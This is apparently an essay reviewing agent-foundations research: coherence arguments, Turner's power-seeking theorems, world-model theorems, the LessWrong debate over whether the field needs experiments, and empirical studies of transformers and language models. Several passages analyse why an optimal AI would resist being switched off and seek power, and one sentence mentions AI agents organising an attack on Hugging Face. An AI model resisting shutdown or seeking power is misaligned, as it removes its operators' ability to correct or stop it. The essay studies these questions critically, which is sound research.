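Another objection concerns completeness, the assumption that an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. If it is indifferent, an extra €100 from the Lisbon employer would make it prefer Lisbon. But the jobs may be so different that the agent still has no preference after the extra €100. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

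This agent can be money-pumped too. It swaps the Lisbon offer with the extra €100 for Oslo, then swaps Oslo for the Lisbon offer without the €100. Each time it accepts something it considers no worse than what it holds, but it ends up €100 poorer. It could have refused the second swap by following a rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows in advance which swaps are coming, can predict its own choices and has no cycles in its strict preferences, it can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference. So an agent can protect itself from this kind of exploitation without maximising the expected value of anything.

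As a side effect, the rule makes an agent that has given up Lisbon plus €100 act as though it prefers Oslo to plain Lisbon, although it has no such preference. After the agent has refused enough options, an outsider might have trouble distinguishing it from one with complete preferences. Whether that makes it dangerous would depend on which options it had happened to turn down.

### Seeking power under most goals

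Other theorems cover most goals rather than all of them. Suppose an AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and later choose one of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. In 6 of them, the outcome with the AI switched off has the highest reward, and in the other 18 the AI does best by staying on. If staying on kept a million outcomes available instead of three, the AI would do best by staying on under almost every assignment.

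Alex Turner and his co-authors proved general results of this sort about optimal policies, which are the policies that collect the most reward possible. Roughly, they considered choices where one action keeps open every outcome that a second action does (allowing for a relabelling of the outcomes), plus others. For any reward function, at least half of the ways of shuffling its rewards among the outcomes make the first action optimal. Because staying switched on and gathering resources usually keep more outcomes available, people took these theorems as support for the fear that AIs with almost any goal would seek power.

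The mathematics is sound, but "most" depends on what is counted. Suppose the rewards attach to complete records of the AI's actions, as in Shah's construction, and not to outcomes. Suppose also that the AI makes ten more yes-or-no choices whether or not its operators switch it off, although the choices have no effect if it is off. Each case then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, so random rewards favour staying on exactly half the time. Changing only what the rewards attach to removes the tendency to seek power.

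Counting outcomes makes more sense than counting records of choices that have no effect, since people want AIs to bring about outcomes. But developers don't assign rewards at random. They could reward an AI for accepting shutdown, and every reward function that does so might belong to the minority, which is the same difficulty that arises when counting minds.

Turner himself later warned against treating the theorems as predictions about trained AI. They describe policies that are optimal for a reward function, whereas training uses rewards to adjust a network and needn't produce one that tries to get as much reward as possible. The boat that circled for points did earn more by abandoning its race, but a network trained to be helpful might learn habits unrelated to maximising a score. The theorems do explain why an AI that really is good at pursuing a randomly chosen outcome would probably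 resist being switched off.

### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the sorting example, proving something about the knowledge of every agent that performs well enough. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether an AI could become generally capable without learning how its environment works, as some roboticists had hoped since the 1990s.

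Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other by some series of actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that never changes. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The agent takes instructions in the form of goals. A goal may be a single step, such as reaching a room, or a sequence of steps, and it may include alternatives. In one example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is between 0 and 1. The agent needn't be perfect or meet any of von Neumann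 and Morgenstern's conditions.

The theorem then states that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals (n) | Agent does at least 90% as well as possible | Agent does at least 10% as well as possible |
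|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

An agent that does a tenth as well as possible on very long tasks must have a good deal of information about its environment, even if it usually fails.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot's wheels slip, so that pushing forward moves it with a probability of 0.3. The experimenter gives the robot a choice between two goals. Both require it to push forward 20 times, returning to the same spot between pushes. The robot meets the first goal if it moves at most r times, and the second if it moves more than r times. It shows its choice by its first action, such as turning left or right.

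If r is 5, the robot has a 42% chance of meeting the first goal and a 58% chance of meeting the second, so a perfect robot picks the second. If r is 6, the chances are 61% and 39%, so it picks the first. The experimenter sees it switch at 6 and infers that pushing forward works about 6/20 = 0.3 of the time. A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the formula. But if it regularly switched much too early or too late, it would fail at more of its goals than the assumption allows. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the robot is built, so the result covers infinitely many designs.

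Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents broke the assumptions, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved with depth at about the rate in the formula. The proof also uses only n goals, not every goal up to depth n. So the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the agent being nearly perfect at everything, at least in small environments.

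Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. An agent whose goals must all be met on the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that observing such an agent's choices gives no useful bounds on the probabilities, however well it performs.

The theorem also offers little reassurance about rare accidents. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that does 90% as well as possible at a depth of 101 could be wrong about that chance by 0.0015, which is 15 times the true figure. The agent could treat the disaster as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

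The original proof covers only agents that never act randomly and can see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, but must assume that δ is less than a half for agents that act randomly. An agent that needs to do only half as well as possible could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also shows that an agent that never acts randomly needs to handle only goals with two alternatives, which is a much smaller set of tasks, and that the error shrinks faster as the tasks get longer.

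Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of extending the theorem to hidden states. Even if an agent could not tell any state from another, the theorem would still imply that it has a model of them all. This happens because the goals refer to the real states, and an agent with unlimited time can achieve the goals used in the proof by acting at random after its first decision. That decision, choosing the likelier alternative, is the only one that takes intelligence. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly. These exceptions matter because a superintelligence will certainly have limited time and observe only part of the world.

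"World model" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the arguments about LeCun's work. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions along with observations, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem concerns information that someone could extract from an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem doesn't favour LeCun's designs over language models, because a language model that met its conditions would also contain a world model in this sense.

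Such theorems can easily prove less than their reputation suggests. An older example is the good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, which people often summarise as showing that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that under certain strong assumptions the controller must not act randomly. Even a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model. The newer theorem avoids this problem because it requires accurate probabilities.

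Even so, the theorem implies almost nothing about motives, because it defines the agent as pursuing whatever goal someone gives it. A superintelligence that meets the theorem's conditions will know a great deal about how its environment responds to its actions, whether or not it descends from GPT-6 Astra, but the theorem doesn't determine what it will do with that knowledge.

### Ideal agents and the ones that exist

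Agent foundations has mostly been a normative study of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. Some researchers would prefer a descriptive theory of the intelligent systems that our universe and our methods produce. They would ask how learnable the world is, which inductive biases suit it, which hard problems have good shortcuts, and how well learning algorithms generalize to new cases. These questions are largely empirical, and the answers would limit what these systems can be like, but they wouldn't apply to every possible mind. Some of these researchers also think "agent" is the wrong starting point, since a language model that can continue a text in anyone's voice doesn't fit the concept neatly.

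The disputes over coherence and power-seeking favour the descriptive side. In both cases, the mathematics does not show that an arbitrary intelligent system will have goals or seek power, so defenders of these arguments have to add facts about training or about what people want to build. A descriptive theory would make those facts its main subject.

One objection to theories of a narrower class of minds is that a superintelligence may fall outside that class. A theory of systems that learn by gradient descent from human text might work very well in 2026 and become useless after one paradigm change. A normative theory, if it succeeded, would still apply, because a superintelligence that improves itself might come closer to the theory's ideal with each revision.

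The strength of this reply depends on where a regularity comes from. The limit on sorting holds in any universe, and a physical limit holds for anything people or AIs could build in this one. As Yampolskiy notes, a mind with infinite computing power could solve any problem by trying every possibility, but a mind with limited resources has to rely on shortcuts that are good enough. A superintelligence will need shortcuts too, although they may be much better than a language model's. A regularity that comes from training on human text will last only as long as developers keep training on it. So parts of a descriptive theory could still hold after a change of paradigm, provided that researchers know what each part depends on.

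The normative reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that self-improvement leads towards one ideal. Shah's construction and the agent with a gap in its preferences both cast doubt on that assumption. An agent could revise itself to satisfy its own preferences better and still be very strange.

If universal claims about minds have to be conditional, researchers need to know which conditions real systems meet, and current systems are the only artificial ones they can examine. A single system can also refute a general claim. For example, one system that programs well but has inconsistent preferences would disprove the claim that anything able to program well must have one consistent set of preferences, whether or not superintelligence will resemble that system.

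Confirming a general claim is much harder. Today's most capable models are trained so similarly that they occupy a very small part of mind design space. Anyone who finds a habit in all of them and expects it in every superintelligence is making the mistake Yudkowsky described, with language models in place of humans. They would need a separate reason to expect the habit to persist, such as a task that requires it or developers who keep using the methods that produce it.

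## Whether a theory of agency needs experiments on current systems

A theorist can accept that one working AI system might refute a general claim about minds and still see no reason to run experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he runs none and spends his time reading mathematics books, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems about agents. To him, being asked what experiments he plans is "like someone asking me why I haven't soldered up a prototype".

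Part of his reason is that powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one just to observe it could be fatal. He also thinks existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, though he is glad that other people study them. But his main reason is that he doesn't think he lacks data. Ordinary scientists see something happen and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he thinks, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what will happen. He doesn't claim that someone with no experience of the world could do this, but he thinks he has learned enough about agents from decades of life and a lot of discussion with other researchers.

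### The comparison with computing

Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. This let people prove things about every possible computer without building one. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Altair notes that people deliberately invented fully general programming languages before they had machines to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have found the theory of computation in the nineteenth century if they had needed it to save the world, but that Archimedes couldn't have, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine.

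The remark about Archimedes is a significant concession, because it implies that a theorist needs some experience of the right kind of thing. It isn't obvious that living among humans is the right experience for understanding agents produced by training, and in 2014 nobody had seen a capable agent of that kind.

Altair also wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, the Entscheidungsproblem, which asks whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. His work on real machines came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident in his version and welcomed the correction.

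The correction strengthens one part of his case, since Turing's theory owed even less to working computers than Altair supposed. But Turing had a precise question that his definition had to answer, and Alonzo Church's very different definition, the lambda calculus, turned out to cover exactly the same functions. When such different definitions agree, people have good reason, even without an experiment, to think they have found a natural concept. Definitions of an agent haven't agreed in this way. AIXI is quite different from an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions, and both are quite different from an agent that carries out whatever instructions it gets.

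Altair's other precedents support his case less. He points out that cosmologists built an extremely precise theory of the early universe without intervening in it, and that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists have measured the sky in great detail, and the physicists who built the first reactor had already measured how neutrons behaved in many smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a reaction. Researchers who experiment on current models in the hope of getting superintelligence right the first time are taking the same approach as those physicists.

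### Can the field need data and still exist?

In June 2026 Fernand0, a writer on LessWrong, argued that it makes no sense to compromise by saying agent foundations is worth doing but needs more contact with data. Fernand0 reasoned that future textbooks either will or won't contain a self-contained network of definitions and proofs about agency. If they do, the field doesn't need data, just as nobody improves the theory of computation by building a computer. If they don't, there is no field to improve, and researchers should direct their experiments at whatever real questions they had muddled together. Someone in the early 1800s who wanted a theory of blueness covering both lapis lazuli and the sky would have been in this second position.

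*Bunk in AF*, a follow-up post, illustrates these two views with Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't. Both agree that some of its work is worthless and that data would improve some of that work. Alice expects a young field to have failures, and thinks data would improve the parts that never belonged in it. Bob thinks data would rescue the few parts worth keeping. Neither thinks the field itself needs data, so we learn very little from their agreement about the bad work.

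Geometry shows what is wrong with the dilemma. Euclid's geometry is a self-contained network of definitions and proofs. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians found other geometries that were just as consistent, in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. Only measurement could show which one describes physical space. Several theories of agency might likewise be consistent and elegant, while only one fits the systems people build. It would then be sensible to say "the field needs more data", meaning that researchers need to find out which theory fits.

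Fernand0 accepts that data might help people apply a theory or decide which parts of it to pursue, but counts this as work outside the field. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where the field ends, which shouldn't matter to a funder deciding whether to pay for an experiment.

Even computation isn't as clean as the dilemma requires. Fernand0's *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, which looks for a principled way to show that the field's goal is impossible, distinguishes four levels at which people define computation: what a Turing machine could ever produce, how difficult different problems are, what is feasible in our universe, and what a particular chip or brain does. The usual rule for feasibility is that the running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The post treats this rule as a fact about our universe, but it is only roughly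 true, because an algorithm can satisfy it and still take far too long for anyone to run, as a critic of Altair's points out.

If agency also has several levels, a researcher could prove theorems about all agents and still need measurements to say anything about the agents that companies train. Fernand0 mentions a similar possibility, that a general theory of agents might exist but contain too little to solve alignment. Similarly, a biologist can learn little about a particular species from the abstract idea of evolution without facts about life on Earth. A general theory that has to be supplemented with data seems more likely than either a complete theory that needs no data or the absence of any theory.

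### The comparison with string theory

Altair's critics on LessWrong doubt he would ever find out if he was wrong. In the comments on his post, Nate Showell compares agent foundations to string theory, whose distinctive effects appear at energies far beyond any experiment. He thinks agent foundations researchers avoid testing in the same way, by studying idealised superintelligent systems. They can look at humans and current AI systems, but in his view they mostly fit their theories to these afterwards. He says they make no testable predictions about current or near-future systems and, unlike early computer scientists, don't expect to be able to test any later.

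Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood his work. Altair wants to understand agency, not only ideal superintelligences, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that he had been describing the field's method, not its goal, and that he doubted the method because it had never led to such predictions. Altair denied that most work in the field uses that method.

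In other replies Altair was more moderate than in the post. He said he hadn't used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality well enough. He will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. He didn't have one after a little over three years, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

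These replies are in tension with the post, because if the finished theory should predict what current systems do, current systems must show at least part of what the theory is about. His claim that they don't was also easier to believe in August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents spent days organising the attack on Hugging Face.

Another critic argues that for every mathematical model that captures something complicated, a huge number of similar-looking models don't, and that a model's elegance doesn't show which kind it is. People remember the elegant ideas that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic also asks whether Altair's theory will apply to humans or to current AI. If it applies to neither, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first powerful AI, which Nate Soares himself expects to be a mess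 with no clearly separate goal inside it.

A commenter called aysja defended pure thought by citing successes such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an aperiodic crystal (one whose structure doesn't simply repeat). The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them. Schrödinger's prediction supports both views, since he got surprisingly far by reasoning, but biologists needed X-ray photographs to find the structure of DNA.

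Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to Altair, suggested that agents may be less like computation than like complex biological systems. Even people who know the laws of such a system often have to simulate or watch it to find out what it does. Theorists can also learn from observation what they need to explain. By Kleiber's law, an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of ¾, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists noticed this pattern long before anyone derived it from how branching networks carry resources around the body.

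### What older theory assumed

*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* complains that the field sometimes fails to state its assumptions. Another critic has tried to list what it assumed about advanced AI before language models:

- An AI's way of making decisions is separate from its model of the world, so engineers could take the decision procedure out and connect it to a different world model.
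- The decision procedure is much shorter than the world model, and people can understand it.
- As AI becomes more powerful, its decision procedure approaches an ideal one that researchers can also write down briefly.

AIXI fits this list. Its world model is an infinite collection of programs, and its decision procedure is one line of mathematics. In a language model, however, the same parameters contain both what it knows and how it chooses. It learns concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" during training, and they are as tangled together in its parameters as everything else it learns. Nobody knows how to extract its reasoning and connect it to different knowledge. According to the critic, larger models only become harder to understand.

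This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prove that a decision procedure is safe and then install it in an AI. It matters much less for theories about behaviour. A money pump works on any agent with the wrong preferences, however it works internally, and the theorem about world models likewise uses only an agent's choices.

The claim that decision procedures converge could also be true of behaviour but false of mechanisms. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator get the same answer to a long division problem by different processes. Similarly, a network's choices could become more like an ideal agent's while its internal workings became more complicated. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure behaviour and mechanisms separately in increasingly capable models, which they have begun to do.

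### Beliefs inside a transformer

Some of the clearest evidence that an abstract theory can predict what training produces concerns prediction, not goals. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. They imagine a hidden process that moves between a few states and produces a symbol at each move. The predictor sees only the symbols. Its belief state is the list of probabilities it gives to the hidden states, which it updates by the rule

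η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief state, x is the new symbol, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the chances of producing x and moving from each state to each other, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. A predictor that doesn't know where in the cycle it is starting gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If it sees a 1, that digit was the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3. If it then sees a 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1.

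At that point the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the beginning, but the chance that the next two digits will both be 0 has fallen from 1/6 to zero. A network that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this information and predict later digits less well. So the theory implies that a good predictor must keep the whole belief state, even if training only tests it on the next symbol.

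Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The ideal beliefs about this process, drawn as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They recorded the 64 numbers that the network carried at its final layer for every possible input, and looked for the combination of those numbers that best matched the ideal beliefs. The same fractal appeared, emerging gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the combination on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, which shows that the fitting method doesn't produce a fractal by itself.

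A further experiment separated belief states from forecasts of the next symbol. The process produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31). This time the team found the pattern only by combining all of the network's layers.

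The mathematics didn't settle in advance whether a trained transformer would store the beliefs in this simple, linear form. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. Training could have produced a solution like that, and only an experiment could show that it didn't. Later work also found that the ideal updating rule needs adjusting. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, changes the way the transformer updates its beliefs.

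These networks were tiny, and the processes they learned had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A modern language model has more than 50,000 tokens and learns from text whose hidden causes nobody can list. An ideal belief state for such text would need more numbers than the network can hold, so the model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet specify how. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to update itself as the rule describes. And because these networks had nothing to choose, the result doesn't show how an agent represents what it wants, only how a network represents beliefs.

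### Do language models approximate the ideal predictor?

When Showell asked for testable predictions, Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, offered one he had already made, that language models would do Solomonoff induction fairly well without any special training. Solomonoff induction is AIXI's way of predicting data by favouring the shorter programs that fit it. Wyeth tested his prediction in *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*.

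The universal distribution assigns each sequence the probability that a random program will output it. Nobody can sample from it exactly, because some programs never stop, but researchers at Google DeepMind had written an approximate sampler. Wyeth used it to produce 10,000 sequences of zeros and ones and gave them to several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He compared their predictions with those of a transformer he had trained on such sequences and those of statistical models that predict each symbol from the few before it.

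The specially trained transformer did best, but not by much, and every version of GPT-2 easily beat the statistical models. Larger versions of GPT-2 weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though they did slightly better on long sequences. The project took a week, and Wyeth trained his comparison transformer for about a tenth as long as DeepMind had trained its own, so its small lead over GPT-2 may be misleading.

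The prediction could have failed, which answers part of Showell's complaint. But its success is weak evidence that GPT-2 works anything like Solomonoff induction, because any good general pattern-finder would probably have passed the same test. One commenter thought that even a model that guessed patterns at random until one fitted would do fairly well, provided it could express a wide enough range of patterns. Wyeth is unsure whether language models approximate the ideal or do something else that happens to work on these sequences. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a stronger theoretical claim, and on that basis recommends giving a model worked examples of the cases where it is least confident.

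In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained a model on the outputs of random computations and tested it on ordinary text, the reverse of testing an ordinary language model on random programs' outputs. He built on *Learning Universal Predictors*, in which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on data from a simulated general-purpose computer.

The theory explains why such training might help with text that the model has never seen. Suppose a predictor mixes many possible sources of data and gives the true source a weight w. The probability m(x) that the mixture gives to some data x is then at least w times the probability p(x) that the true source gives it. In bits,

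−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + log₂(1/w)

With w = 2⁻²⁰, not knowing the source adds at most 20 bits in total, or 0.02 bits per character over 1,000 characters.

Bloem fed random characters through small networks with random parameters, then fed the results through more such networks. This produced sequences with some structure but no human content. He trained transformers on about 20 million of them. Without further training, the transformers predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code substantially better than a statistical model that learned from the same passage as it went along, and larger transformers did better. When Bloem trained one further on real text or code, it reached good performance about a million examples sooner than a model trained from scratch.

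Bloem's models did worse on most of the artificial tests, where they couldn't beat the simple statistical model. One of these tests was a string of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, which a universal predictor should predict easily. The theory led Bloem to a training method that partly works, but his models are still far from the ideal predictor. If developers could make the method work at scale, future models might rely less on human text, and would then be less likely to keep the traits that current models get from it.

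### What models conclude about Newcomb's problem

Decision theory has been a large part of agent foundations, and its standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box.

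Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends choosing the action that would be the best news, and taking one box is good evidence that the million is there. If the predictor is right with probability p, evidential decision theory favours one box whenever

p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

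which holds if p is more than 0.5005. Even a predictor barely better than chance is enough.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem Newcomb-like when an action is evidence about things it doesn't cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) argues that such problems are fairly common. AI makes them more common, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. When one copy decides whether to cooperate with another, its decision is excellent evidence about what the other will do.

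Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of questions to test how language models reason about such cases. Some questions test capability and have an answer that all decision theorists accept. Others test attitude, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Attitudes varied a lot between models, and the models that did better on the capability questions tended towards evidential decision theory.

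This hints that models' reasoning converges as they improve. But models are trained on what people write about these puzzles, and better models may simply reproduce the opinions of the writers they learn most from. A similar trend in systems that had never been trained on decision theory would be much more interesting. Even that would show only what answers capable systems tend to reach, not which theory is right.

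Models may also act differently from how they answer a questionnaire. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies behaviour more directly and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answered at random would agree 34.1% of the time. The results are directly relevant to how groups of agents will behave, whatever philosophers conclude about Newcomb's problem.

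### Two measurements of coherence

Coherence is supposed to make an advanced AI resemble the agents in the theory, but people use the word for several different things. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* follows Bagiński in separating three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains what the system does, how closely its behaviour fits some self-consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Two studies of language models appear to disagree about coherence largely because they measure different things.

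Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of possible states of the world, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

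P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. A model is coherent in this sense if one set of utilities fits all its choices well. More capable models fitted better, and they were less likely to have circular preferences of the sort that a money pump exploits.

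Critics object that this method forces the model to pick one of two options, even if it has no preference. Small changes in wording or format can also change the answers. Averaging over both orders of the options removes a simple bias towards whichever comes first, but it makes a model that always picks the first option look the same as one that is indifferent. A model that chooses an outcome in a one-line answer also may not work towards it, just as many people say they prefer saving a stranger's life to owning a new car but still buy the car.

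Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes. They ran models on the same tasks many times and divided the error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all of it variance, so its incoherence is 1. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their mistakes became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and in several cases larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

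Both sets of results can be true of the same model. A beginner at chess may always prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, yet blunder in a different way every game. *Utility Engineering* would rate her as coherent because her preferences are consistent. An accounting program that always charges tax twice has no preferences, but the hot-mess measure would rate it as coherent because its mistakes are consistent. Neither measure alone establishes that a system pursues a goal over a long time, which is what worries people who fear a power-seeking AI.

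The hot-mess measure, incoherence, is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise as a model gets better. Suppose a new model reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the new model makes far smaller errors and is more consistent than the old one. People who expect superintelligence to fail in random, harmless ways need to show that the variance itself stays large, not just its share of the error.

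Comparing the two results helps theorists, although neither result shows whether arguments from coherence are right about superintelligence. Anyone who claims that capable agents become coherent now has to say whether they mean consistent choices, consistent mistakes or steady pursuit of a goal. Theorists could have made these distinctions without data, but two sets of measurements that seem to conflict make them much harder to overlook.

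### What a theorist can use experiments for

People who say a theory needs experiments can mean at least three things. An experiment might suggest a concept that nobody had thought of, check that a formal concept describes a real system, or test whether a theorem's assumptions hold.

Someone who believes agent foundations is purely mathematical can easily accept experiments that test a theorem's assumptions, since they show which real systems the theorem covers. In the experiment on world models, the method also worked fairly well on agents that didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A mathematician might take this as a hint that a stronger theorem exists and try to prove it.

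They also don't object to checking that a concept applies to a real system. Altair says he will look for concrete applications when he has a theory that makes strong claims. Fernand0 would accept such checks as long as nobody counted them as part of the theory. The belief-state experiment is a good example of such a check because the mathematics of ideal prediction existed for years before anyone looked for it in a transformer.

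The disagreement is over whether theorists need experiments to find concepts. Altair thinks he has already observed agents enough to do without experiments. His critics think his familiarity with humans is likely to mislead him about AI. There are historical examples on both sides. Turing developed his theory of computation without computers, but nobody would have guessed Kleiber's law, which relates animals' metabolic rate to their mass, without measuring animals. Experiments on language models are too recent to show which example the study of agency resembles. So far they have mostly confirmed or corrected concepts that theorists already had.

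By waiting until he has a theory before checking it, Altair also risks spending years proving things about a definition of an agent before finding out that it is wrong. He could test a half-finished definition much sooner by copying the design of the belief-state experiment, in which Shai and colleagues knew exactly what the ideal beliefs were because they had built the process that produced the data. A theorist could similarly train small networks in a simple world to pursue goals that the theorist chose, confirm from their behaviour that they pursue them, and then see whether the proposed definition of a goal picks out the right one. If the definition failed on these networks, it would be a poor one to rely on for a superintelligence. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to work on larger models, whose goals nobody knows in advance.
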